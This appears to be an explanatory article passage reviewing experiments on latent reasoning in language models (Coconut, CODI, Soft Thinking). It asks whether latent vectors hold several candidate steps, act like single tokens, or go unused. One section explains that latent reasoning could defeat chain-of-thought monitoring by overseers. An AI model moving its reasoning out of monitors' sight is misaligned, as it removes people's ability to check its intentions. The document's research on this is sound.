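# Does continuous latent reasoning collapse to discrete tokens or shortcuts? The evidence and the tests

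## How latent reasoning works and the ways it could fail

In latent reasoning, a language model works through a problem in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of written words. Most of today's reasoning models write their intermediate steps as ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its internal state back to itself a few times and then answers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Latent reasoning is attractive partly for its speed, but the bigger hope is that a single vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas writing a step out means choosing one.

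Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this often doesn't happen. Some models treat the vector much like one ordinary word. Others carry out the usual calculation step by step in vector form. Still others answer straight from the question, with little or no use of the vectors. It helps to start with the ordinary written loop, because every latent method changes one part of it.

### Writing a chain of thought

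A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has an embedding, a fixed vector that stands for the token at the model's input. The model passes the embeddings of all the text so far through a stack of layers, and at the last position the top layer produces a vector called the hidden state, h. An output matrix, W, converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

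p = softmax(W h)

The decoding program picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw from p. That token's embedding becomes the next input, and the process repeats. Attention still lets later positions use internal vectors from earlier ones, but only the chosen token passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

This loop matters because the number of layers is fixed, so one pass allows only so much computation. Each written step gives the model another pass with an intermediate result already in hand. A problem from GSM8K-Aug shows what the steps look like. GSM8K-Aug is a training set of 385,620 grade-school arithmetic problems, which researchers made by prompting GPT-4 to enlarge an older set called GSM8K. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, give an example about a company of 600 employees: 30% got a promotion, 10% got a bonus, and the question is how many got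 neither. The chain of thought is four equations:

- 600 × 30 / 100 = 180
- 600 × 10 / 100 = 60
- 180 + 60 = 240
- 600 − 240 = 360

The other common task is ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built to require search. Each problem gives a set of statements about made-up categories and ends with a choice between two answers. One problem asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The answer is lempus, because Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. The problem also contains a couple of dozen other statements, many of which don't help answer the question. On average, a problem has 23 names and categories, 36 links between them, and a shortest correct path of 3.8 links.

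When a model reasons in a written chain, it has to put its progress into one token at each step. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 40,960 bits. The larger figure is only a capacity, and the calculation doesn't show that a model fills it with anything useful.

### Feeding back a vector instead

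Coconut makes a very small change to the loop. After the question comes a marker that switches the model into latent mode. From then on the hidden state goes straight back in as the next input, and no token gets chosen:

- written chain: next input = e(chosen token), where e is the embedding
- Coconut: next input = h

Each vector fed back in this way is a latent thought. A second marker returns the model to text. Hao and colleagues tried training a classifier to decide when to stop, found that a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, and mostly used the fixed number.

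An ordinary pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn what to do with them. Hao and colleagues taught it with a staged curriculum that removes the written steps from the front, a step at a time. On arithmetic they put in two latent thoughts for each step they took out. For the employee problem the stages go like this:

- Stage 0: four written steps, then the answer.
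- Stage 1: two latent thoughts, the last three written steps, the answer.
- Stage 2: four latent thoughts, the last two written steps, the answer.
- Stage 3: six latent thoughts, the last written step, the answer.
- Final stage: six latent thoughts, then the answer.

On ProsQA they used one thought per step and six stages after the initial one, since the longest problems take six steps.

The training loss covers only the text that follows the latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that this trains the model to produce thoughts that help predict that text, not to compress the steps the thoughts replaced. They think this leaves the model free to find representations that work better than words. But the loss falls just as far if the model predicts the text correctly without using the thoughts, so it could also learn to ignore them.

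CODI, the method from Shen and colleagues, drops the stages and trains one model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task the model gets the question and learns to write out the steps and the answer. In the student task the same model, with the same weights, gets the question, produces six latent thoughts and learns to give the answer. A third term in the loss ties the two together. It looks at the colon in "The answer is:", immediately before the answer, and penalises the average absolute difference between the student's and the teacher's internal activations there, across all layers:

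loss = α × (teacher loss) + β × (student loss) + γ × (activation difference)

The weights α, β and γ set the balance between the loss terms. The gradient of the last term flows only through the student's run, so it pulls the student towards the teacher and not the reverse. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's results or internal states. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back.

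With GPT-2 as the base model, removing the matching term cut accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% of a model that answers with no intermediate steps. Shen and colleagues also left the last written step out of the training text. Otherwise, the teacher could copy that step's result (360, in the employee problem) straight into the answer, and its activations at the colon would carry little of the reasoning. Keeping the step lowered accuracy to 31.7%. As with Coconut, no term in the loss specifies what any particular latent thought should contain.

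Soft Thinking needs no training at all. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, keep the probabilities p but skip the choice of a single token. The next input is an average of all the token embeddings, with the probabilities as weights:

next input = Σₖ pₖ eₖ

Here eₖ is the embedding of token k and pₖ is its probability. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second, an average called a soft token. Before averaging, the method drops the unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It returns to ordinary text once the most probable token is the end-of-reasoning marker. Because the model was not trained on such mixtures, long runs can degenerate into repetition. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule that ends the reasoning early once the probabilities have been sharply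 concentrated for several steps in a row.

Zhang and colleagues give a practical reason for feeding the model a mix of token embeddings instead of its raw hidden state. Models under about 7 billion parameters typically use one shared matrix for input and output, which makes it feasible to train them to accept hidden states as inputs. Larger models typically have two separate matrices, so a raw hidden state fits the input badly. A soft token is a mix of embeddings, so it always lies among those the model can already process.

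They also offer a mathematical argument. The true probability of an answer y to a question x is an average over every token t that the model might write next:

p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

Soft Thinking averages the tokens and runs the model once on the result, instead of running the model on each token and averaging the outputs. The two methods give the same result if the model's output depends linearly on that input. Repeating this at every step would combine exponentially many written chains into one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a linear approximation. It is the weak point of the argument because transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) contain many nonlinear operations, and only experiments can show how large the error is.

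### Scale, use and what is at stake

Most of the evidence on the trained methods comes from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters. Hao and colleagues also tried Coconut on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the gains were smaller than on GPT-2. Soft Thinking needs no training, which made larger models practical to test, and Zhang and colleagues used two with 32 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Findings on a 124-million-parameter model, whether positive or negative, may well not carry over to a frontier system.

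As of September 2026, no leading developer appears to have said publicly that a released model reasons in any of these three ways. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the closest case. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, in which an anonymous source said that Astra uses "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His reply neither confirmed nor denied that Astra is looped.

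A looped transformer runs each token through the same layers more than once before it produces the next token. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that passes each token through its 22 layers twice. The output is still an ordinary token, which becomes the next input, so the model can still write a readable chain of thought. Coconut, CODI and Soft Thinking differ because they change what passes from one position to the next. Raschka thinks it highly likely that OpenAI's Astra uses some looping, and points out that it still produces written reasoning. The *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes monitoring its chains of thought. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not attribute this to latent reasoning.

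The report caused alarm because people can check reasoning that is written down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that overseers can read a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave, although they will miss some misbehaviour. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, lists a shift towards latent reasoning as one of four threats to this kind of monitoring.

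Latent reasoning can also save time. On GSM8K, CODI replaces about 25 written tokens with six latent thoughts and two markers, which cuts the 1-billion-parameter model's time per problem from 0.73 to 0.27 seconds.

How much harder latent reasoning is to read than written reasoning depends on what the vectors contain. If they contain the usual intermediate steps, a monitor might be able to decode them. If the model doesn't use the vectors to produce its answer, even decoding them perfectly wouldn't show where the answer came from.

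### Reading a vector with the logit lens

The standard first tool for looking inside is the logit lens. Normally only the top layer's hidden state goes through the output matrix. The logit lens applies the same operation to a hidden state from any layer ℓ:

p⁽ℓ⁾ = softmax(W h⁽ℓ⁾)

The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the vector most resembles. For a latent thought in Coconut, these are the tokens that the model would have been most likely to write at that point in text mode.

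Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, give a clear example from a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut. In the problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution would be 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The top-ranked token was 30 at an early latent position, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last. Some positions in between gave only separators or an end-of-text marker.

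A reading like this shows that a vector resembles a token, not that the model uses the information. The lens may decode a number from a vector even if later computation never uses that number. The lens can also miss information that a vector carries in a form that doesn't line up with any token.

### Four hypotheses

A toy puzzle adapted from one in Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach's *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) helps separate the possibilities. Rex is a dax. Every dax is both a wug and a zug. Every wug is a blicket, every zug is a fep, and every mib is a gorple. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?

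The correct path runs from dax through wug to blicket. The zug branch stops at fep, which isn't one of the options. Suppose the model slightly favors the wrong branch at first, with a probability of 0.6 on zug and 0.4 on wug.

In **superposition**, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define it, a hidden state encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. To help with reasoning, later computation must also use those candidates. The first vector would then encode both wug and zug, and the second would extend wug to blicket and zug to fep. Only blicket is an option in the question, so the model can still choose it despite the early lean towards zug. Hao and colleagues likened this to breadth-first search, in which a program explores every branch one level at a time.

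**The mixture acts like one ordinary token.** *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) proposes that in Soft Thinking, the model relies mainly on the token with the most weight in the mixture. If the input is 0.6 of zug's embedding plus 0.4 of wug's, the model moves to fep and gets stuck, just as it would if it had written "zug". Replacing the mixture with the plain zug token would hardly change the run.

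**The vectors could carry out an ordinary step-by-step calculation.** The first thought carries wug and the second carries blicket, as in a correct written chain. The vectors needn't match the embedding of any word, so replacing one with the plain token might break the calculation. But the model still follows only one path, so if the first thought carries zug, it has the same problem as a written chain. The main advantage over text is brevity. The crossword example looks like this kind of calculation.

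In **a shortcut**, the model gets the answer from the question by a route that doesn't depend on the latent thoughts. The route can be a surface cue, some regularity in how the puzzles are made that gives away the right option. It can also be sound reasoning that the layers do while processing the question. They may connect blicket to wug to dax to Rex before the first latent thought exists. The thoughts might then show blicket from the beginning, or nothing of interest.

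| Hypothesis | First vector | Second vector | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | wug and zug, both in use | blicket and fep, both in use | blicket |
| One token in disguise | a mixture that acts like zug | acts like fep | a guess, unless the model recovers |
| Step-by-step calculation in vectors | wug | blicket | blicket |
| Shortcut | anything, perhaps already blicket | anything | blicket |

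ProsQA's graphs keep many categories on either the correct answer's side or the wrong answer's side, and the two groups are balanced in size so that a model can't simply pick the bigger one. This removes one surface cue, but it doesn't stop a model from tracing the links while it processes the question, and a path of three or four links may be short enough for GPT-2's 12 layers. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) also argue in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* that ProsQA's simple and repetitive structure makes surface cues easier to exploit than they are in arithmetic.

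Both the disguised token and the calculation in vector form count as discrete collapse, because the vector only does what written tokens could have done. Different hypotheses can also be true of different problems. A model might take a shortcut on ProsQA and calculate step by step on GSM8K-Aug, or do each on different problems from the same dataset.

The logit lens alone won't always distinguish these hypotheses. If it shows both wug and zug in the first vector, that fits superposition and a disguised token equally well, because the mixture contains both words whether or not the model uses both. The final answer helps even less, because three of the four hypotheses in the puzzle lead to blicket with the same number of vectors.

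## Why higher accuracy and shorter reasoning do not settle the question

Much of the interest in latent reasoning goes back to one set of results on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in several ways. Coconut solved 97.0% of the test problems, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its steps and 76.7% for one that answered directly. Coconut used 14.2 tokens per problem, counting each latent thought as a token, while the written chain used 49.4. On ProntoQA, an older and easier set of true-or-false questions about similar made-up categories, Coconut scored 99.8%, written reasoning 98.8% and direct answers 93.8%.

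Coconut compared less favorably on arithmetic. It scored 34.1% on GSM8K, about twice the 16.5% for direct answers, but written reasoning scored 42.9%. Coconut used 8.2 tokens, compared with 25 for written reasoning.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe reproduced these results by retraining GPT-2 with the published code. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 98.0%, written reasoning 74.2% and direct answers 76.0%, and Coconut used 15.5 tokens against 51.6 for written reasoning. Their arithmetic results were also close to the originals. But with Llama-3.2-1B as the base model, written reasoning scored 95.2% on ProsQA and Coconut 97.6%, so Coconut's lead shrank from more than 20 points to about two. Much of the original gap seems to reflect how badly GPT-2 writes out these solutions. Hao and colleagues found that their written-reasoning model often produced links that weren't in the problem, or followed real links to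 the wrong category.

### Four ways to get the same table

Hao and colleagues attribute Coconut's lead on ProsQA to superposition. That hypothesis predicts the results in the table, but the other three can also explain them.

Accuracy and token count could be identical whether the vectors carry out an ordinary calculation, act like single tokens, or contribute nothing because the model uses a shortcut. If the vectors carry out an ordinary calculation one link at a time, the model still has to choose the right branch, but training might have made it better at choosing, and it doesn't have to write a whole sentence about yumpuses without error. It also needs only one position per link, where the written chain needs about ten tokens. Much the same is true if each vector acts like a single token, since one token per step is already far shorter than one sentence per step.

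The token count is even less informative than the accuracy, because the experimenters chose it. Coconut averages 6.0 more tokens than direct answers on both ProsQA (14.2 and 8.2) and GSM8K (8.2 and 2.2), which matches the six latent thoughts that Hao and colleagues fixed in advance. The count would be the same whether the model used those thoughts or ignored them.

Hao and colleagues also tested iCoT, a method from Deng and colleagues that removes the written reasoning steps one token at a time during training, without replacing them with latent thoughts. On ProsQA, iCoT scored 98.2% with 8.2 tokens, slightly better than Coconut on both accuracy and length.

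### How much comes from training

Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out a basic flaw in the comparison with direct answers. Coconut and CODI both train on worked solutions, but the direct-answer model does not. In the puzzle about Rex, a direct-answer model would learn only that the answer is blicket. Coconut's early training stages would also include the steps that Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug, and every wug is a blicket. A model could learn from these steps how to trace links, and keep that skill after the written steps are removed.

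Some latent models are also trained for longer. In the replication on ProsQA, GPT-2 made 50 passes over the training data with Coconut and 40 with CODI, but only 25 with written reasoning or direct answers. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, since on Llama every method made 10 passes over the ProsQA data and Coconut still scored 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for direct answers. However, the training text still differed between the two Llama models.

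Hao and colleagues' results suggest how much the training matters. They tested versions of Coconut that each lacked one component. One version kept the staged curriculum but had no latent thoughts. Another kept the curriculum but filled the latent positions with a pause token, which gave the model extra positions to compute in without feeding its hidden states back as input. A third kept the latent thoughts but skipped the curriculum and trained directly on the final stage.

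| GPT-2 trained with | ProsQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Latent thoughts, no curriculum | 76.1 | 14.4 |
| Curriculum, no latent thoughts | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Curriculum, pause tokens | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| iCoT | 98.2 | 30.0 |
| Coconut (curriculum and latent thoughts) | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Written chain of thought | 77.5 | 42.9 |

On ProsQA, the curriculum alone accounts for almost all of the 20-point gain over direct answers, and latent thoughts without the curriculum produce no gain. Hao and colleagues noticed this and suggested that the model's computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic tasks. That reading is sensible, but it does not fit well with their other claim that Coconut does well on ProsQA because latent thoughts let it search.

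On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut beats the pause-token version by 10 points, so feeding the hidden states back does seem to help. iCoT complicates this a little, because it removes the steps more gradually and reached 30.0% by going straight to the answer, only about four points below Coconut. Hao and colleagues took the iCoT figure from Deng and colleagues' paper and didn't train that model themselves.

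### One model that answers in three ways

To separate the effects of training from those of computation at run time, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each of their models to answer in three modes: directly, with written reasoning, or with latent reasoning. They took this method from an earlier experiment by Cywiński and colleagues. The training loss is the sum of the losses for the three modes, weighted equally. At test time, marker tokens select the mode. An end-of-reasoning marker straight after the question makes the model answer at once. A start marker begins written reasoning, or latent reasoning if the program feeds back six latent thoughts before adding the end marker. All three modes share the same weights and training data, so any difference in accuracy has to come from what happens between the question and the answer.

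They trained 12 of these models, one for each combination of dataset, base model and latent method. Each cell below gives accuracy for direct, latent and written answers, in that order.

| Latent method and base model | GSM8K (%) | ProntoQA (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 / 22.1 / 41.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.2 / 94.2 / 88.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2 / 30.1 / 59.4 | 94.9 / 94.9 / 94.6 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 98.4 |
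| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 / 33.7 / 37.2 | 94.5 / 94.8 / 94.4 | 79.8 / 80.0 / 72.6 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1 / 33.7 / 53.6 | 93.4 / 93.4 / 99.6 | 96.8 / 96.4 / 94.8 |

Coconut's advantage over direct answers disappears on both logic tasks with both base models, and CODI's latent mode stays within 0.4 points of its direct mode. The gap closed because the direct mode improved. GPT-2 scored 76.0% on ProsQA when trained only on direct answers, and 94.2% in direct mode after the combined training with Coconut. Written reasoning scores below the direct mode on ProsQA in all four models, so its low score there is not evidence that latent thoughts do anything special.

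On arithmetic, latent reasoning improves accuracy only slightly or lowers it. Coconut scores 0.3 points lower than direct answering on GPT-2 and 0.9 points higher on Llama. CODI gains 5.9 points on GPT-2 but loses 2.4 on Llama. Cywiński and colleagues had found a 4.9-point gain for CODI on Llama, so whether it helps or hurts seems to vary between training runs. Both results are far below the 24.7-point gain in the original CODI paper, which compared a latent model with a separately trained direct-answer model.

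The arithmetic rows are weaker evidence than the logic rows because the combined training damaged latent reasoning on arithmetic. Coconut on GPT-2 got 33.1% when trained separately and 22.1% as one mode of three, while written reasoning hardly changed (41.6% and 41.3%). CODI on Llama fell from 56.0% to 33.7%. Perhaps the easiest solution for a model that must also learn direct answers is to use the same route in latent mode. If so, the experiment underestimates what a dedicated latent model gets from its thoughts. On ProsQA the latent mode stayed within about four points of the separately trained models, so this objection is much weaker there.

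### Changing one ingredient at a time

Training a separate model for each condition avoids that problem, provided the conditions differ in only one respect. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) built two matched controls of this kind for Coconut in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*.

The first control removes the feedback, as Hao and colleagues' pause-token version did. It keeps Coconut's format and curriculum but gives the latent positions learned vectors that are the same for every problem. These positions can still attend to the question and compute in their layers.

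The second control keeps the feedback but disrupts the curriculum. With probability 0.3, training uses a stage other than the scheduled one, so the model also trains on problems with more or fewer written steps removed than scheduled. If accuracy depends mainly on having latent thoughts, this change should have little effect on it.

| Model | GPT-2, ProsQA (%) | GPT-2, GSM8K (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K (%) |
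|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 35.7 | 99.6 | 33.2 |
| Pause positions, no feedback | 95.4 | 26.4 | 99.8 | 26.8 |
| Shuffled curriculum, with feedback | 96.0 | 30.8 | 99.8 | 51.7 |
| Written chain of thought | 79.0 | 41.9 | 96.8 | 53.3 |

On ProsQA, removing the feedback lowers GPT-2's accuracy by 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems, and does not lower Llama's. The 95% confidence intervals for the two GPT-2 models overlap (95.4 ± 1.8 without feedback and 98.0 ± 1.3 with it). The training setups also differed, since Aswal and colleagues used a batch size of 256 for Coconut and 128 for the pause model on this task. Still, a model with no latent feedback comes close to Coconut's headline result and shows some of the internal patterns that other researchers had read as signs of search.

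Feedback helps on arithmetic, by 9.3 points on GPT-2 and 6.4 on Llama. These gains agree with Hao and colleagues' 10-point gap and are the best evidence in these comparisons that latent thoughts contribute something at run time. They don't show whether the thoughts hold several candidates or one ordinary intermediate result, since a vector that carried "180" from one step to the next would help just as much.

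The shuffled curriculum raised Llama's arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 51.7%, almost level with written reasoning, using the same architecture and number of latent thoughts. It lowered GPT-2's accuracy by about five points. On Llama, changing the training schedule moved the score almost three times as far as the feedback did. But the model kept nearly all of its accuracy when Aswal and colleagues removed its latent thoughts. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on those thoughts, so the higher score doesn't show that latent reasoning had caught up with written reasoning.

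### Legal moves in chess

These controls use small models on two tasks. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) found a similar pattern in chess with Qwen3-14B. After learning to imitate 12,002 examples, each with a position, a strong move and a five-part written explanation, the model made a legal move in only 38 of 100 test positions. A Coconut-style curriculum then replaced the first two parts of the explanation with four latent thoughts, and the share of legal moves rose to 48%. Reinforcement learning, which scored only the final move, raised it to 61%. A comparison model that kept the whole explanation in words reached 52% after reinforcement learning.

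On these numbers, latent reasoning looks both better and shorter than written reasoning. Kshirsagar then filled the four latent positions with one vector that was the same for every board. The model still made legal moves in 58% of board positions, the same score as with its real thoughts in that set of tests. With random noise in place of the thoughts, it scored 60%. The model from before reinforcement learning stayed at 48% under both changes. Kshirsagar concludes that training had built the improvement into the weights, and that the model wasn't using the thoughts as a scratchpad.

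The comparison with written reasoning is weak. With 100 positions, a difference between 61% and 52% could easily be chance, and the latent model scored 56.7% when Kshirsagar tested it on 1,000. The model also still wrote three of the five parts of its explanation, so the latent thoughts replaced less of the written reasoning than in Coconut's final stage. Kshirsagar had planned to replace all five parts, but stopped when the third stage cut legal moves to 19%. The model also never learned to play well, matching a chess engine's preferred move 9% or 10% of the time at every stage, about as often as random legal moves would.

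### Allowing more latent thoughts

A more direct way to look for run-time reasoning is to give the model more latent thoughts. Written chains often get better results with more steps, so if latent thoughts do similar work, adding more should also help, at least on problems that need them. Hao and colleagues found tentative support for this on GSM8K, where accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of latent thoughts for each written step from zero to one to two.

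The rise doesn't seem to continue. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Coconut, using between 6 and 21 latent thoughts. They used the same grade-school arithmetic data and spread the extra thoughts evenly across the three stages of the curriculum.

| Latent thoughts | Accuracy (%) | Speed relative to written reasoning |
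|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.65 | 3.14× |
| 9 | 33.48 | 2.53× |
| 12 | 31.29 | 2.08× |
| 15 | 32.35 | 1.77× |
| 21 | 32.65 | 1.38× |

These results show little sign of the modest improvement that Amos and colleagues describe from adding thoughts. The best score is less than a point above the first, and using 21 thoughts gives the same score as using six but loses most of the speed advantage. With any number of thoughts, Coconut was no more accurate than answering directly, which scored 34.11% on this model. Written reasoning scored 60.50%.

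Accuracy could stay flat as thoughts are added for several reasons. Six thoughts may already be enough for problems that mostly take a few steps. Longer sequences are also harder to train because the learning signal has to travel back through every thought. Amos and colleagues tested Coconut as a competitor to their own method, mostly with its default settings, and more careful tuning might have helped. Still, the result is consistent with a shortcut, since accuracy stays level with direct answers regardless of the number of thoughts.

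### A second module for latent reasoning

Perhaps the problem is that one network has to do everything. Liu and colleagues' design uses two. A base model processes the question, and a second network, the coprocessor, uses the base model's internal state to produce latent vectors. The base model takes these vectors as extra input and then answers. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of this design on GPT-2 and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3. The best version trained both networks together, and with 12 latent vectors on GPT-2 it got 99.0% on ProsQA and 31.5% on GSM8K.

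Their most useful comparison was with a single model that had no coprocessor and instead received 12 learned vectors as extra input, much like the pause positions above. This model reached 97.7% on ProsQA and 26.5% on GSM8K with half as many trainable parameters. On Qwen-3 the two designs were practically equal, at 99.5% each on ProsQA and 38.6% against 38.5% on GSM8K. The curriculum mattered much more than the second network. Without the curriculum, the two-network version on GPT-2 got 11.2% on GSM8K, about 20 points less than with it.

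GSM8K accuracy stayed mostly flat and sometimes dipped as Coda-Forno and colleagues added more latent vectors, and Coconut showed the same dip. In training on general text, however, more vectors improved next-token prediction. The vectors were also largely redundant. On GSM8K, the directions that accounted for nearly all the variation in one vector captured on average 91% of the variation in another.

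One experiment in the same work points the other way. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19). With four numbers, accuracy rose up to eight latent vectors and then fell at 16. Coda-Forno and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises overlap between the vectors:

loss = (next-token loss) + λ × (average squared cosine similarity between different latent vectors)

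With λ set to 3, accuracy on Countdown at 16 vectors rose from 51.1% to 62.6%, and it now rose steadily with the number of vectors. The same penalty made no consistent difference on GSM8K. The Countdown result is hard to explain if latent vectors are always unused, because a model that ignored them would be unlikely to improve with each added vector. The evidence is still indirect, because the penalty also changed how the model trained and accuracy doesn't show what the vectors contained.

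## Why a mixture of tokens often acts like its most likely token

Accuracy is weak evidence of what a latent vector contains. Soft tokens allow a more direct test because researchers know which embeddings went into each one and in what proportions. They can therefore compare the model's response to the mixture with its response to each token alone.

Take the puzzle about Rex again, with a soft token made of 0.6 zug and 0.4 wug. If the model kept both branches, its prediction for the next token would be close to this average:

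p(next | mixture) ≈ 0.6 × p(next | zug) + 0.4 × p(next | wug)

Soft Thinking relies on this approximation. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of average as its standard for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. If only the top token affects the prediction, the result will be close to p(next | zug) rather than the average.

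### Comparing the mixture with each token alone

Wu, Lu and colleagues made this comparison in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They used Soft Thinking to run QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and collected its predictions over nearly a million reasoning steps. For steps with a mixed input, they ran the model three times: once on the mixture, once on its most probable token and once on its second most probable token. They then compared the predictions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

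JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. JS is zero when P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2, when they have no outcomes in common. The JS values clustered around zero when the mixture was compared with its top token, but were often close to the maximum when it was compared with its second token.

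That result would be unsurprising if the top token made up nearly all of each mixture. So Wu and colleagues also looked for steps where the top two tokens led to very different predictions, and set their weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. They applied the logit lens at every layer, taking the top ten tokens for the mixture and the top five for each token alone, so the mixture's list had room for both. In the first two or three layers, the mixture's list overlapped more and more with both single-token lists. After that, its overlap with the first token's list kept rising until it was complete, while its overlap with the second token's list fell, though not to zero, because the two tokens shared some predictions.

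This is the best evidence in the paper that the network itself discards the second token, since that token makes up 40% of the mixture. But lists of top-ranked tokens are a coarse measure and could miss a small effect on the probabilities.

If the model follows the top token at every step, Soft Thinking should behave much like greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Wu and colleagues joined the top token from each soft step and measured how much of the resulting text matched the greedy text in the same order. It matched much more closely than ordinary sampled text did. But the match weakened as the text went on, and at some steps the model's prediction from the mixture differed from its prediction from the top token alone. So the other tokens in the mixture have some influence, though it is usually small.

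They also tested three models with 32 billion parameters on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science and programming. The average scores were:

| Model | Greedy text (%) | Sampled text (%) | Soft Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 |

Soft Thinking scored below sampled text on all three. On the DeepSeek model it scored almost the same as greedy decoding, as the single-token explanation predicts. QwQ fits that explanation less well. Greedy decoding scored slightly higher than sampling, but Soft Thinking scored below both, so something other than greediness must have lowered Soft Thinking's accuracy. Perhaps the mixtures act as a slightly damaged version of the top token.

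### How mixed were the mixtures?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also ran Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B, this time on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Every 50 steps they applied the logit lens at five layers and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy, measured here in nats (using natural logarithms), is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Across the model's layers, entropy was nearly identical with soft tokens and with ordinary text. It was high in the early and middle layers, then close to zero at the top. If the model carried several candidates through its layers, entropy should have stayed higher with soft tokens.

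The two runs had produced different texts, so this comparison was loose. To make a tighter one, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues stopped a Soft Thinking run every 50 steps and replaced only the current soft token with its top token, leaving the earlier soft tokens unchanged. The hidden states barely changed. The average cosine similarity between the states with and without the replacement was 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

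But the same table gives the entropy of the mixing weights, and for QwQ it averages just 0.18 nats. For a mixture of two tokens, that corresponds to weights of about 95.5% and 4.5%:

−0.955 ln 0.955 − 0.045 ln 0.045 ≈ 0.18

A soft token may act like its top token because the network discards the other tokens, or because they had very little weight in the mixture to begin with. Entropy measures how evenly that weight is spread, and an even mixture of two tokens would have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

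A rough calculation shows how much the second reason could explain. Suppose the two embeddings have equal length and are at right angles. Then a 95.5–4.5 mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its top token before it enters the network, so a network that preserved the mixture perfectly could easily produce a similarity of 0.996. For a 60–40 mixture, the starting similarity would be 0.83, which would make it much easier to tell whether the network discards anything.

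Entropy also varied a lot between steps. The table gives a mean of 0.18 nats and a spread of 0.34, apparently a standard deviation. You would get the same figures if 22% of the steps had an entropy of 0.82 nats and the rest had none. So some steps were probably well mixed, and an average over all steps describes them poorly. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that the uncertain steps mostly involved choices between prepositions or punctuation marks. Even a perfect mixture of "(" and "{" wouldn't help a model explore two solutions to a problem.

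### Giving every token the same weight

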